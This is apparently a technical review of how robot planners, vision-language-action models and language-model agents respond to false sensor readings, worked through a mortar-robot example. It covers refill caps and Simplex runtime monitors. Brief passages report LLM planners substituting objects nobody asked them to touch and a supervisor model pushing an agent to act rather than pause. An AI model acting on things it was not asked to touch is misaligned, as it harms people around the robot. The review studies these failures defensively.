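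A planner can include sensor faults among the states it tracks. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) simulated a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside a physical system and uses its data. The model had four states: normal, a noisy sensor, a drifting sensor, and a change in the physical system. A classifier recognised drift almost every time but labelled about 79 percent of noisy-sensor readings as normal. A planner that tracked the probability of each state and allowed for the classifier's typical errors still earned about 95 percent of the reward available to one that was always given the true state.

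That result comes from a test that favoured the planner. The researchers chose each repair's probability of success and used the same model for planning and simulation, so the simulation could produce only faults that the planner's model included.

### Faults that are missing from the model

Bayes' rule multiplies a state's old probability by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a state that starts at zero stays at zero. If the planner's model has no state for a stuck sensor, the probability of a stuck sensor stays at zero however many strange readings arrive, and the planner has to attribute them to something else.

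Suppose the mortar robot's model includes only an empty or a full hopper, independent sensor errors in 1 percent of readings, and refills that fail one time in ten. After two empty readings, the robot calculates a 99.5 percent probability that the hopper is empty and refills it. The sensor still reads empty. In this model, either the refill failed or the sensor erred, and a failed refill is much more likely, so the probability of an empty hopper is now 92 percent. Another empty reading raises it to 99.9 percent, and the robot refills the hopper again.

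If the model also has a state for a stuck sensor, starting at the 20 percent that remained in the half-and-half example, the same evidence leads to a different choice. After one refill with no change in the reading, the probability of a stuck sensor rises to 70 percent, and another refill looks like a bad choice.

Kaelbling and colleagues define the planning problem as one where the robot starts with "a complete and correct model". Chattopadhayay and Halder's method gives a language model a belief state computed outside it. They admit that if the planning model is wrong, "none of the guarantees survive", and that older belief planners have the same weakness. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing and Reactive Sensor Attacks* (2021) analyses a player who mistakes sensor failures for another kind of random failure. In one example, she cannot tell two states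 apart, and no action is sure to reach the goal from both.

EPFL researchers had earlier tried to fill such gaps from experience. In *Circumventing Robots' Failures by Embracing Their Faults* (Witwicki and Mondada, 2015), the same type of small robot had to build a wall from cubes that did not align themselves. It often failed, for instance when a crooked cube kept it from lining up with the wall. The researchers accepted such faults as normal and listed each action's possible bad outcomes alongside the intended one. When the robot's plan ran into an unlisted outcome, they added it. The robot also counted how often each fault occurred and used the frequencies to choose between plans. Because wall building alternates between fetching a cube and adding it, the robot could plan again between cubes with updated figures.

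The paper is a two-page overview and gives no success rates. Its method deals mostly with actions that go wrong, and its planning model treats the robot's current state as known. If a level sensor were stuck, a refill would seem not to raise the level. The natural entry to add to the list of unexpected outcomes would be "refilling sometimes fails", which leaves out the stuck sensor.

### How the error grows

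Most robots replan at short intervals or whenever something unexpected happens. This helps when the robot's information improves between plans, but a stuck sensor gives the same false reading each time. Suppose the mortar robot orders a delivery that takes two hours and replans every five minutes. If the planner checks the level but not the orders already placed, it will have ordered 24 deliveries before the first one arrives. A cap on refills and orders would stop this even if the fault went undiagnosed.

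An error stored in the robot's memory can affect later jobs. The robot might record that its hopper ran out after 120 kg and conclude that a 500 kg load yields only 120 kg of usable mortar. It would then order 2,500 kg for the next wall, which needs 600 kg. Replacing the sensor would not correct this, because the false rule no longer depends on the sensor.

Most research on this problem is on language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions and keeps notes for later use. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes agents that treat their stored notes as accurate without checking them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent did worse when it stored its own imperfect routes as examples than when it stored correct ones.

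In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted wrong values in an agent's memory and found 80 percent of them still there at the end of the dialogue. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. These were question-answering tasks, so the figures don't carry over to construction robots, but they suggest that the mortar robot should keep its raw dispensing log as well as its conclusion that the hopper ran out.

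*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes reusing a stored error from reproducing it. An agent reproduces an error when it acts on a faulty rule and derives the same rule again from the results. The mortar robot would do this if its rule made it refill after every 120 kg and it then recorded that each load had lasted 120 kg. The paper does not treat this growth in errors as inevitable, and a single wall built from a full hopper would contradict the rule.

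In a fleet, one robot's mistake can mislead the others through shared data. Suppose five mortar robots share one stock record. One robot deducts 500 kg for a refill, but only 120 kg fits in its hopper and it returns the rest, so the record is 380 kg too low. If the record then falls below the reorder level, all five robots may each order 500 kg, for a total of 2,500 kg. A supervisor who asks the other four for confirmation will get the same answer from each because they all read the same entry, which makes this a common-cause failure in the data. The record would be safer if each entry included its source sensor and time, and if one robot's order blocked the others from placing the same one.

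Once a check reveals that the hopper was full all along, the robot can cancel the order and return the stairwell's mortar, but only if it recorded which actions depended on the false shortage. *AquaMend* (2026) describes software that compares the expected loss from checking again with the expected loss from undoing earlier actions.

Spilled mortar sets and can't be recovered, so the check should come before the refill. A planner error can also leave a plan without its check. The simulated missions in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) include such plans, in which an irreversible action has moved to the front or the sensing step before it is missing.

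### When the shortage is real

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a true empty reading as a fault. The hopper may be empty after 120 kg because the loader was interrupted and put in only that much, or because a hose has leaked. A planner that subtracts 120 from 500 would then wrongly conclude that 380 kg remain. The software on ispace's first Moon lander made the same kind of mistake when it rejected a correct altitude reading.

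A penalty of 20 for carrying on with an empty hopper may also be far too low. If the robot keeps laying blocks with too little mortar between them, the wall can look sound from the outside, and someone may have to take it down later. If the penalty is 500 instead, and the probability of an empty hopper is 67 percent, the expected penalty is 335 for carrying on, still 33 for refilling, and 2 for checking. Refilling without checking is now better than carrying on without checking, but checking first is still best, even when the probability of an empty hopper is as low as half a percent.

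False alarms make the software more likely to dismiss later empty readings. If a run of them raises its estimate of the false empty rate from 1 to 10 percent, the next empty reading implies only a 17 percent probability of a real shortage. At the original costs, checking is still better, at 2 compared with 3.4 for carrying on. But if the software classifies the sensor as stuck, it ignores further readings. The probability returns to the 2 percent average and the robot carries on, so no empty reading will stop it when the remaining mortar runs out.

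Planners in research models also do worse when they suspect faults too readily. Najafi and Mirzaei give their planner a reward of 1 for leaving a healthy system alone and a penalty of 0.1 to 0.5 for correcting a fault that isn't there. In a small test, *AquaMend*'s method recovered in seven of eight scenarios under every setting tried, but a bias towards assuming failure increased the average loss.

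A decision to ignore the level sensor should therefore expire at a set point. The mortar robot could ignore the sensor until the dispensing log reaches, say, 400 kg, and then stop for a check regardless of how much mortar the log shows is left. Until then, it can monitor signs that depend on neither the sensor nor the log, such as a drop in pump pressure or a gap in the bead of mortar on camera. If it can't check the hopper itself, it can do work that is right whether or not mortar is running low, such as cutting blocks for the next row, until someone has looked inside.

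## Experiments on learned controllers and language-model planners given bad input

If the mortar robot orders an unneeded delivery, an engineer can trace the order to a recorded fact, "the hopper is empty". A vision-language-action model has no such record because it is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The practical way to test how it handles bad input is to supply some and watch the robot. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does short household jobs on a table, such as putting a bowl on a plate.

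### A black camera and a frozen camera

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of camera failure in a simulated robot controlled by either π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, or GR00T, a model from NVIDIA. The robot had a scene camera overlooking the table and a wrist camera beside the gripper. The researchers either turned one camera's image black or froze it at the moment the fault began. The other camera worked normally, and the models also received the arm's measurements of its hand and finger positions.

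A black image contains no information about the scene, whereas a frozen one goes out of date as the robot moves, like the reading of a jammed level gauge. With each fault present from the start, the models completed these shares of their tasks, in 450 runs per condition:

| Camera fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
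| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Freezing the camera image did more harm than blacking it out in every pairing. During the first second of a wrist-camera freeze, the models commanded almost exactly the same directions as with a working camera, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds their commands were nearly unrelated to the correct ones. The frozen image probably kept showing the hand before it had moved, so the models kept commanding the initial movement. Similarly, the stuck gauge at Buncefield let the tank keep filling.

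Blackout, by contrast, could immediately change the direction of movement, and it made the gripper switch more often between opening and closing.

Frozen and black wrist cameras differed even more in their physical results than in their success rates. On one group of ten tasks, with 150 runs per condition, π0.5 knocked or pushed other objects more than 2 centimetres in 43 percent of runs with a frozen camera and 5 percent with a black one. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in 36 percent of runs with the frozen camera and none with the black one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82 percent of runs with a frozen camera and 3 percent with a black one.

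The timing of the freeze also mattered. When the wrist camera froze only after the gripper had closed, π0.5 still succeeded in 69 percent of runs, presumably because it no longer needed a close view of the object. When the scene camera froze at that point, it succeeded in only 7 percent.

When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, blackout seemed worse than freezing in one respect, as both models dropped the object more often with a black image. For models that also received the hand's measured position, the difference was 2 to 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference was large for versions trained without that measurement. GR00T dropped the object in 43 percent of runs with a black image and 7 percent with a frozen one.

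The group repeated part of the test on a real WidowX, a small robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. The π0.5 version with position measurements succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine of ten when the scene camera's image was black, and five of ten when it was frozen. It failed every time when either fault affected the wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. Ten trials per condition are too few to give exact success rates. When an image froze, the simulated arm tended to run towards its joint limits, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

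A simple program could detect both faults before the frames reached the network. It could check for an entirely black frame, and a stuck-value check would flag an exact repeat of the previous frame. Neither test would detect that a camera had slipped on its bracket.

### An object that only one camera shows

In another part of the study, Suh and colleagues nearly created a false shortage by making the objects on the table invisible to one camera while leaving them in place and visible to the other.

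Hiding the objects from the wrist camera reduced success from at least 93 percent to 3 percent for π0.5 and to zero for GR00T, although the scene camera still showed everything. The arm kept moving, and in about the first five seconds π0.5 displaced other objects in 20 percent of runs, or 33 percent when it had no position measurements. Hiding the objects from the scene camera reduced success less, and GR00T with position measurements still succeeded in 83 percent of runs.

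The second camera was therefore of little use as a backup for the wrist camera, even though its images contained the missing information. A backup sensor helps only if the software can switch to it when the other fails, and ordinary training had not required these networks to do that.

The researchers also paired wrist-camera and scene-camera images taken ten frames apart and checked which image the commands followed. π0.5 followed the wrist camera 77 percent of the time early in a task, but followed the scene camera about 62 percent of the time while carrying an object. In a voting scheme, an engineer chooses how to settle disagreements between sensors, whereas which camera π0.5 followed depended on its training and the stage of the task.

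### Bumped cameras, poor calibration and slow control

A working camera can also give bad input if it is in the wrong place. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the LIBERO tasks the same but changed the robot's hardware and set-up in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. They tested nine models in 881,500 runs. The paper's conclusion gives the models' normal success rate as 93 to 98 percent, but its results table gives 84 to 98 percent.

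For the eight models that ran all the tasks, average success fell from 93 percent without faults to 91 percent at the mildest level, 77 percent at the middle level and 51 percent at the highest. The mildest faults included a camera twisted by 2 degrees, so small misalignments had little effect on success.

The most harmful fault depended on the level. In the middle of the range, moving a scene camera 20 degrees around the table and nearer or farther away did the most harm, leaving success at 45 percent. Some failures with moved cameras were unavoidable because an object never came into view, but this explains only a small part of the damage. The success rate of the model OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23 percent in one condition where the objects always stayed in view.

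One level higher, the worst fault was a control loop running at 5 commands a second instead of 20, which cut the success rate to 15 percent. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17 percent of each requested movement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to command larger movements than they need. At 5 commands a second, the arm completes about 64 percent and overshoots. It moves nearly four times as far per command as it does at the normal rate, even when every image is accurate.

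At the highest of the five levels, a calibration error that rotated every movement by 25 degrees did slightly more harm than moving or twisting the camera. X-VLA was barely affected by the calibration error, with 97 percent success averaged over all five levels. Most of the models command a small step from the current position, so errors can add up, but X-VLA commands a destination and can keep correcting the remaining distance. With a moved scene camera, its success rate was 30 percent, among the lowest of the models.

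### Two benchmarks that disagree about position errors

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, misleading instructions, noisy position data and delayed commands. Over 93,800 runs, success rates fell from 79–97 percent to 40–63 percent, depending on the model. These figures are averages over three levels of severity, so they are not directly comparable with the 51 percent in LIBERO-RIG, which covers only the highest level.

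Covering 10 to 40 percent of the image did the most harm, leaving the models with an average of a third of their normal success rate. They kept an average of 39 percent of it with noise in the reported hand position, and just under half with motion blur or delayed commands. Models with similar averages could fail in quite different ways. Under the strongest motion blur, the model π0.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of trials and the model TBD-VLA in 64.5 percent.

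Some of the loss may come from differences between the disturbed and normal runs other than the disturbances themselves. Saving the images as high-quality JPEG files, a change a person would hardly notice, lowered success by 22.5 percentage points for π0.5 and 34 for AVA-VLA. Adding one irrelevant object to the table reduced π0.5's success rate from 97 to 75.5 percent, but with five such objects the rate was 93 percent. If clutter caused the drop, five objects should do more harm than one. The ranking of faults is probably more reliable than the size of the overall drop.

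The two benchmarks produced conflicting results on false position data, even for OpenVLA-OFT, which was tested in both. In LIBERO-RIG, its success rate was 96 percent with random errors of up to 5 centimetres in the reported hand position. In LIBERO-MOR, its success rate was 52 percent with errors of about 1 centimetre and 11.5 percent with errors of about 5 centimetres.

A follow-up test by Cui and colleagues may help explain this. In their main experiment, only the neural network received the false position, while the lower-level controller that moves the joints still used the true one. The network apparently compensated by using its view of the arm. When they instead put a 2-centimetre error into the controller's estimate, success fell from 96 to 47 percent. Chen and colleagues describe their noise as a change to the network's input, so it should have been similarly harmless. Their results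 look more like those of the controller test, though differences in the trained models or the connecting software could also be responsible.

The controller test is more realistic for a working machine. Cui and colleagues point out that a real fault in a joint sensor would affect both the network and the controller. On the excavator HEAP, the measured joint positions also determine the remaining stroke of each cylinder, so even a network with a clear view of the bucket would depend on them.

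### Whether training on altered images helps

LIBERO-RIG includes a useful comparison. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT, but its developers trained it further on altered scenes, including ones with a moved scene camera. Averaged over all levels, the two models succeeded as follows:

| Fault | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 59% | 79% |
| Scene camera twisted | 70% | 87% |
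| Scene camera's field of view changed | 87% | 92% |
| Wrist camera moved and twisted | 73% | 72% |
| Movements rotated by poor calibration | 67% | 66% |

The training helped with the scene camera but not with the wrist camera, which the training had not altered. It was very unlikely to help with calibration faults, because they do not change the camera's image at any given arm position.

Suh and colleagues found somewhat broader benefits when they blacked out a camera in 20 percent of π0.5's training samples. Although the training included no frozen images, success with a frozen scene camera rose from 3 to 53 percent, and with a frozen wrist camera from zero to 30 percent. The model's attention shifted towards the other camera, so it may have learned to rely less on the faulty one, but the shift alone seems to explain little of the improvement. When the researchers imposed a similar shift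 on a version without this training, success with a black scene camera rose only from 22 to 27 percent, compared with 95 percent for the trained version.

Higher success rates did not always come with safer movement. In a version without position measurements, training with the wrist camera blacked out reduced excessive joint speeds when that camera froze, but raised the share of time the arm spent touching other objects from 6 to 10 percent.

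The same conflict appeared with a repair that needs no retraining. The researchers replaced the network's internal code for the faulty image with an average code from normal training images. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5's success rate rose from 23 to 65 percent, but the share of runs in which it displaced other objects also rose, from 7 to 13 percent. The researchers suggest that the network treats the average code as a real view and moves more freely. With frozen cameras, the replacement reduced both contact and excessive speed, perhaps because an average view is less misleading than an outdated one.

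### Language models and missing objects

A planner built on a language model usually works from text, such as a list of the objects in a room, rather than directly from images. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the list does not match the instruction. They gave twelve language models 2,574 prompts based on two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model had to write the goals a robot should achieve, such as the soap being inside the washing machine.

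The researchers altered the prompts in four ways. They mentioned in the instruction an object that was not in the room, removed a needed object from the list of objects in the room, replaced names in the list with synonyms, or swapped the whole list for one from an unrelated room.

Removing a needed object is the closest of these to a false shortage. The intended answer is to write no goals, because the robot lacks something it needs. Between 8 and 55 percent of the removed objects still appeared in the models' goals in VirtualHome, and 3 to 29 percent did in BEHAVIOR, where the instructions are simpler. With the list from an unrelated room, the ranges were 20 to 71 percent in VirtualHome and 0 to 26 percent in BEHAVIOR.

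Some plans avoided the missing object but still were not sensible. A model told to turn on an absent washing machine turned on the shower instead. Another model's output stated that there was no cat to pick up, then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers.

HEAL treats the object list as correct, so it counts any mention of a missing object as an invention. That judgement is wrong if the washing machine is in the room and a detector has overlooked it. A model that plans to use the machine anyway is then right by luck, and an empty plan only delays the job. Substituting another object is the dangerous response, because the robot then acts on something nobody asked it to touch. A robot that can't find the gravel reserved for its job and takes some from another pile would be making the same kind of mistake.

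Telling a model which objects it had invented reduced its errors. Llama-3-8B mentioned 37 percent of the removed objects at first, 31 percent after a general reminder and 5 percent after feedback that named the invented objects. When the list came from an unrelated room, it still mentioned 25 percent after the specific feedback. Such feedback requires a checker with a correct list, but in a false shortage the list is wrong.

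All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, Chakraborty and colleagues found that newer models and more reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned 51 percent of the removed objects in VirtualHome, or 39 percent with extended reasoning off. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned 8 percent. The study scored only the written goals, so it does not show how often a robot would have carried them out.

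### Did the planner make no difference?

*Alpha*, the test system that gives a robot old position data, also compares two planners, the language model Llama-3 and a fixed script that always has the correct positions and produces the standard sequence of movements. Each planner had to make a simulated arm pick up a red block and put it down in a marked zone, with the same starting positions and faults.

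In 60 matched pairs of runs with normal conditions or physical and sensor faults, both planners succeeded 33 times, and in no pair did one succeed where the other failed. The paper concludes that the language model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under such faults. A breakdown of the 60 pairs gives a different impression:

| Condition | Pairs | Successes for each planner | What decided the outcome |
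|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | Standard movements were enough |
| Old position data | 15 | 15 | The error was smaller than the gripper's tolerance |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | Whether the block slipped during the lift |
| Target out of reach | 15 | 0 | The test software shifted the target after planning |
| Old data and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | Whether the block slipped during the lift |

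Each planner makes one plan at the start and can't revise it. In 35 of the pairs, the decisive fault came after planning, when the same lower-level controller was carrying out the movements for both planners, so the quality of their reasoning could have had almost no effect on how these runs turned out.

The test with old data was very mild. The software was set to delay data by up to 1.5 seconds, but the data were at most half a second old because the simulation had no earlier history when the planner received them. The block had settled by 2.5 centimetres in that time, and the gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 centimetres, so either planner could grasp the block without detecting that the data were old.

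The statistics are also weaker than they look. The significance test in the paper uses only the pairs with different outcomes, and there were none, so its result of p = 1 is not evidence that the planners are equal. A better question is how large a rate of disagreement d could have gone unseen. If the pairs were independent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence would follow from

(1 − d)^60 = 0.05

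which gives d = 0.049, or about 5 percent. But the five runs at each setting of the unreachable target were exact repeats. Counting each group of five as one test leaves at most 48 separate pairs and raises the limit to about 6 percent. Even this limit applies only to tasks as simple as this one.

The two planners behaved differently. With the target shifted by a medium distance, the script left the block 22 centimetres from the centre of the zone, and the language model left it 32 centimetres away. The language model's runs also went outside the permitted workspace at the low and medium settings, while the script's did so only at the highest.

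The language model and the script also differed sharply when the test software damaged the text of the plan. The language model failed all 15 of these runs because a format check rejected its damaged plans and the arm stayed still. The script succeeded in all 15 because it never writes its plan as text. By the paper's formula, the mildest setting damages a plan only 46 percent of the time. Five failures out of five at that setting would have a 2 percent chance of occurring, so the fault may have been stronger than intended. Rejecting the damaged plans was still a good outcome, since a robot that receives a garbled plan should not move.

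The 60 pairs are good evidence that any planner that cannot look again and try another grasp will fail when the grip slips. An experiment to test whether Llama-3 reasons well about faults would have to give it the conflicting evidence and a choice of what to do next.

### A language model in charge of real robots

The planner in *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) does have such a choice. The group, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, used OpenAI's o3 model to direct two robots. The model reads a short text description of the scene, chooses one action, receives a report of success or failure, and chooses again. The group ran a one-armed indoor robot on real hardware but tested a farm robot only in simulation. The paper describes individual episodes and gives no success rates.

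The real robot had trouble with outdated information. Although its instructions described the scene description as a snapshot that could go out of date, the robot sometimes put an object down without checking for free space. In a long task to move everything to one table, it placed a box without looking at the table again. The box landed safely because the table still had plenty of room.

In another test, the robot had to carry a box with a multimeter inside to another table. It could not look at the table while holding the box without tipping the multimeter out, so it correctly inspected the table first and then fetched the box. This time, the instructions explicitly prohibited placing anything on an unseen surface, which suggests that the model could plan an inspection when given a firm rule.

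A person also pressed the robot's emergency stop after it chose to pick up a screwdriver with a movement that would have hit the table. The model checked for events, found that the arm could no longer move and correctly waited. After the stop was released, it tried to pick up the screwdriver again, apparently without reevaluating that choice, until the person asked for a power drill instead.

The simulated farm robot had to scan plants at several points. When its battery reading changed to "low", it interrupted the work, returned to the charger and later resumed where it had left off. The battery really was low in this test, and the group did not try a false reading. With a reading stuck at "low", the same routine could keep the robot at its charger or send it back there repeatedly. The model could react only between actions, because it had to query for new events. If the warning came just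 after a long drive began, the robot would finish the drive first.

Part of the design discourages caution. The instructions prohibit inaction while a command remains unfulfilled, and a second language model prompts the planner to continue if it discusses a feasible task without attempting it. Lima and colleagues added this second model because the planner sometimes explained a solution but did nothing. They configured it to accept a stop when the task is impossible, the robot is blocked or a person has to give consent. A robot with a doubtful sensor reading may fit none of these exceptions, since it can still act and nobody has told it to ask.

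### Scoring a robot that stops or asks

Most of these experiments count only completed tasks, so a robot that stops safely scores zero, the same as one that knocks everything off the table. The difference matters most when the robot cannot complete the task. On the ten tasks for which Suh and colleagues measured physical effects, π0.5 with a frozen wrist camera never succeeded and displaced other objects in 43 percent of runs. Stopping immediately would have given the same success rate without displacing those objects.

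With a black wrist camera the choice is less clear, because the model still succeeded in 21.3 percent of runs and displaced other objects in 5.3 percent. Let V be the value of a completed task and D the cost of displacing something, and suppose that stopping costs nothing. Continuing is worthwhile only if

0.213 × V > 0.053 × D

that is, if a displaced object costs less than about four times the value of the task. On a kitchen table it may well. If the displaced object is a scaffold pole, the robot should stop. Neither model had a separate output for reporting that it could not see. Each produced only hand movements, rotations and gripper commands.

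A few of the tests do reward restraint. In HEAL, the correct response to a missing object is an empty plan, and the format check in *Alpha* keeps the arm still. Suh and colleagues mention ActFovea, a system that compares images, robot state and actions and triggers a safe failure when an old image keeps repeating. Lima's group also observed refusals, for instance when someone told the farm robot to fly to Paris, but an impossible command is easier to recognise than a plausible false reading.

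None of these experiments used heavy machinery. The closest counterpart is Zhao and colleagues' camera-guided digging network on a scaled-down excavator, but their trials did not include a frozen camera. A light arm on a table meets no soil resistance or dust, and the LIBERO tasks that Suh and colleagues used last at most 15 seconds, so slow sensor drift would barely have time to develop.

None of the robots had to load, fill or stock something to a set amount. To test directly how a robot responds to a false shortage, researchers could give it a container to fill, a gauge that sticks at half full and a supply it could keep drawing on. The score would include how much the robot took from the supply after the container was full, and whether it stopped to check or asked someone.

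## Limits on action that hold when a reading is wrong

A gauge stuck at half full can make a robot keep requesting material, but limits can still control how much it takes. Bounded autonomy means that a machine chooses its own actions only within limits that people set in advance on place, quantity, force, time or type of action. Such limits can contain the effects of an undetected false shortage, as long as they do not depend on the same faulty reading.

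### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Work area | A haul truck's software keeps it inside a mapped boundary | A satellite position that is several metres off |
| Speed and force | A relief valve caps the oil pressure in an excavator's arm | A valve setting that is too high |
| Quantity per period | A mortar robot takes no more mortar than it has pumped out | Air in the pump, so that each stroke delivers less than the software assumes |
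| Tools and materials | A robot may take gravel only from one marked pile | A marker on the wrong pile |
| A person's approval | A supervisor must agree before an excavator digs near a gas pipe | A screen that shows only the excavator's own map |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, recommends that software check every requested action before the robot carries it out. The software can allow the action, restrict it, refuse it or refer it to a person. For example, if engineers have tested a movement only in an empty workspace, the robot might have to make it more slowly when someone is nearby.

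Limits that change with conditions depend on sensors to detect those conditions. If a robot slows down only when it detects a person, a missed detection leaves it at full speed, so it also needs fixed limits. The survey recommends that force and collision protection work separately from the task-planning software, and that this software be unable to override the protection. Mechanical stops and clutches limit movement or force without any software.

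Human approval suits irreversible actions when there is time to think. It does not suit fast hazards, because people react too slowly to prevent many collisions. It also adds little if the person sees only the doubtful reading, as the operator at Bagnell Dam did on the night of the Taum Sauk breach. A supervisor approving a hopper refill, for example, should see a photograph of the inside of the hopper as well as the level reading.

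### A refill cap for the mortar robot

The mortar robot's hopper was full at 500 kg, the robot has dispensed 120 kg, and the level sensor has stuck at empty. The planner wants to fetch 500 kg. A separate program counts pump strokes and multiplies them by the mortar delivered per stroke. Let D be the total dispensed since someone last confirmed that the hopper was full, and F the total refilled since then. The cap is

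next refill ≤ D − F

The robot may fetch 120 kg, whatever the level sensor reports. Once it has done so, F is also 120 and the cap falls to zero. The sensor still reads empty, so the planner requests another refill, but the robot can't fetch any more mortar until it has pumped more out.

The cap also prevents the later mistakes in the plan. The store's 200 kg of free mortar covers a 120 kg refill, so the robot does not need to take the stairwell's mortar or order more to replace it.

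Pump strokes are not a perfect measure. If the pump draws in some air, the count is higher than the amount dispensed, and a refill of the counted amount will not fit. Suppose tests show that the count is never more than 5 percent too high. The cap then becomes

next refill ≤ 0.95 × D − F

which allows 114 kg. If the count is in fact exact, the hopper ends up slightly less full after each refill, and after 2,000 kg of pumping it is 100 kg below full. Someone then has to fill it to the top, confirm the level and restart both totals.

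The cap also works when the shortage is real. If a loader was interrupted at the start of the shift and put in only 120 kg, the hopper is empty, but the robot can still fetch 114 kg and carry on. It will have to refill more often than usual, which is a sign that something is wrong.

The capped refill fits in the hopper whether or not the reading is correct, so the planner can act on a less certain reading. Without the cap, if a spill counts as a loss of 100 and running on empty as a loss of 20, refilling makes sense only when the chance of a false reading is below 17 percent. If the cap reduces the loss from a mistaken refill to 1, for the wasted trip, the threshold rises to 95 percent.

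Orders need their own cap, because a stuck sensor could cause 24 repeat orders of 300 kg each, or 7,200 kg in total. If the wall needs 600 kg of mortar, the site manager might cap orders for it at 660 kg to allow for waste. The cap would stop the robot after two unneeded orders.

### Keeping a limit independent

A limit must not depend on the sensor whose errors it guards against. At Buncefield, all three filling alarms took their level from the gauge that had stuck. A software boundary around a work area has the same weakness if it relies on the satellite receiver used to steer the machine. If the receiver places a truck 5 metres too far west, the truck can drive 5 metres past its eastern boundary. An earth bank along that side would stop the truck regardless of the error.

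A limit can depend on a sensor in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a programmer simplifies the refill cap by leaving out F and resetting D to zero whenever the level sensor reads full. This works just as well in normal use. But if the sensor is stuck at empty, D never resets, the cap stays at 120 kg after each refill, and the robot can refill the hopper until it overflows. Weighing each refill on a separate scale and subtracting its weight from the cap prevents this.

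Two sensors of different types can also fail from the same cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists shared clocks, processors, power supplies and calibration procedures among the possible causes. If one processor handles both the level sensor and the stroke counter, a crash could freeze both values. A frozen counter is fairly harmless, since the cap stops growing and the robot runs short of mortar. But a counter that restarts with a leftover value from the previous day could allow a refill that is far too large.

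An engineer can look for such links by tracing every input of a limit back to its source, then feeding the machine a false level reading and trying to make it exceed the limit. The test has to include the physical surroundings, because an independent limit can still be in the wrong place. The backup probes at Taum Sauk, for example, were mounted higher than the lowest part of the wall.

### Handing control to a simpler program

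Enforcing a refill cap takes a single comparison, but keeping a moving machine safe requires predicting where it will go. The Simplex architecture does this with a complex controller, a simple verified controller, and a runtime monitor that selects which one controls the machine. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) explains the aim as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

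Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a version for a small wheeled delivery robot. It repeats these steps 20 times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state x′ that the robot would reach with this command.
3. The monitor checks whether x′ belongs to the set A of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can bring the robot back to its path without breaking a safety limit.
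4. If x′ is in A, the robot carries out the command. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The simple controller therefore takes over when x′ lies outside A. Because the monitor checks the next state before the robot reaches it, the robot is always in a recoverable state at the takeover, provided that the prediction is right and the robot started in such a state. In this design, the complex controller resumes control once the robot is close to its path again. In an earlier design, described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it resumes control after a minimum time instead.

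The backup controller can be as simple as a single fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, whose backup controller rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

The set of recoverable states must account for the machine's stopping distance. Suppose a driverless dumper must stay 2 metres from the edge of a trench, and its simple controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop, so it can still recover at 4 metres from the edge but not closer. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point: shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the machine can move between checks. With a check every 0.05 seconds, the dumper can move 0.1 metres between checks, so the monitor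 should switch to the simple controller at 4.1 metres.

Jäger and colleagues found that such a short look-ahead works only if the machine behaves exactly as the model predicts. Their robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while they reversed the complex controller's steering commands. In 4,000 simulated runs with ideal motion, looking ahead 0.05 seconds was enough. It was not enough in a simulator with wheel slip or on the real robot, as the largest deviations show:

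| Look-ahead | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 3.3 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.8 m | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |

The real robot also drove sharper curves and used more combinations of backup controllers, so the columns are not directly comparable. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, it broke the 1-metre limit only in tests where the monitor could switch between two backups. If the dumper needed the same look-ahead, its monitor would have to switch 5 metres from the trench instead of 4.1.

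The group also used a neural network trained on recordings of human driving to control the robot on an urban track. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path in three runs, and the backup intervened about once per run, for about a second at most. The monitor's calculation took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, out of the 50 available.

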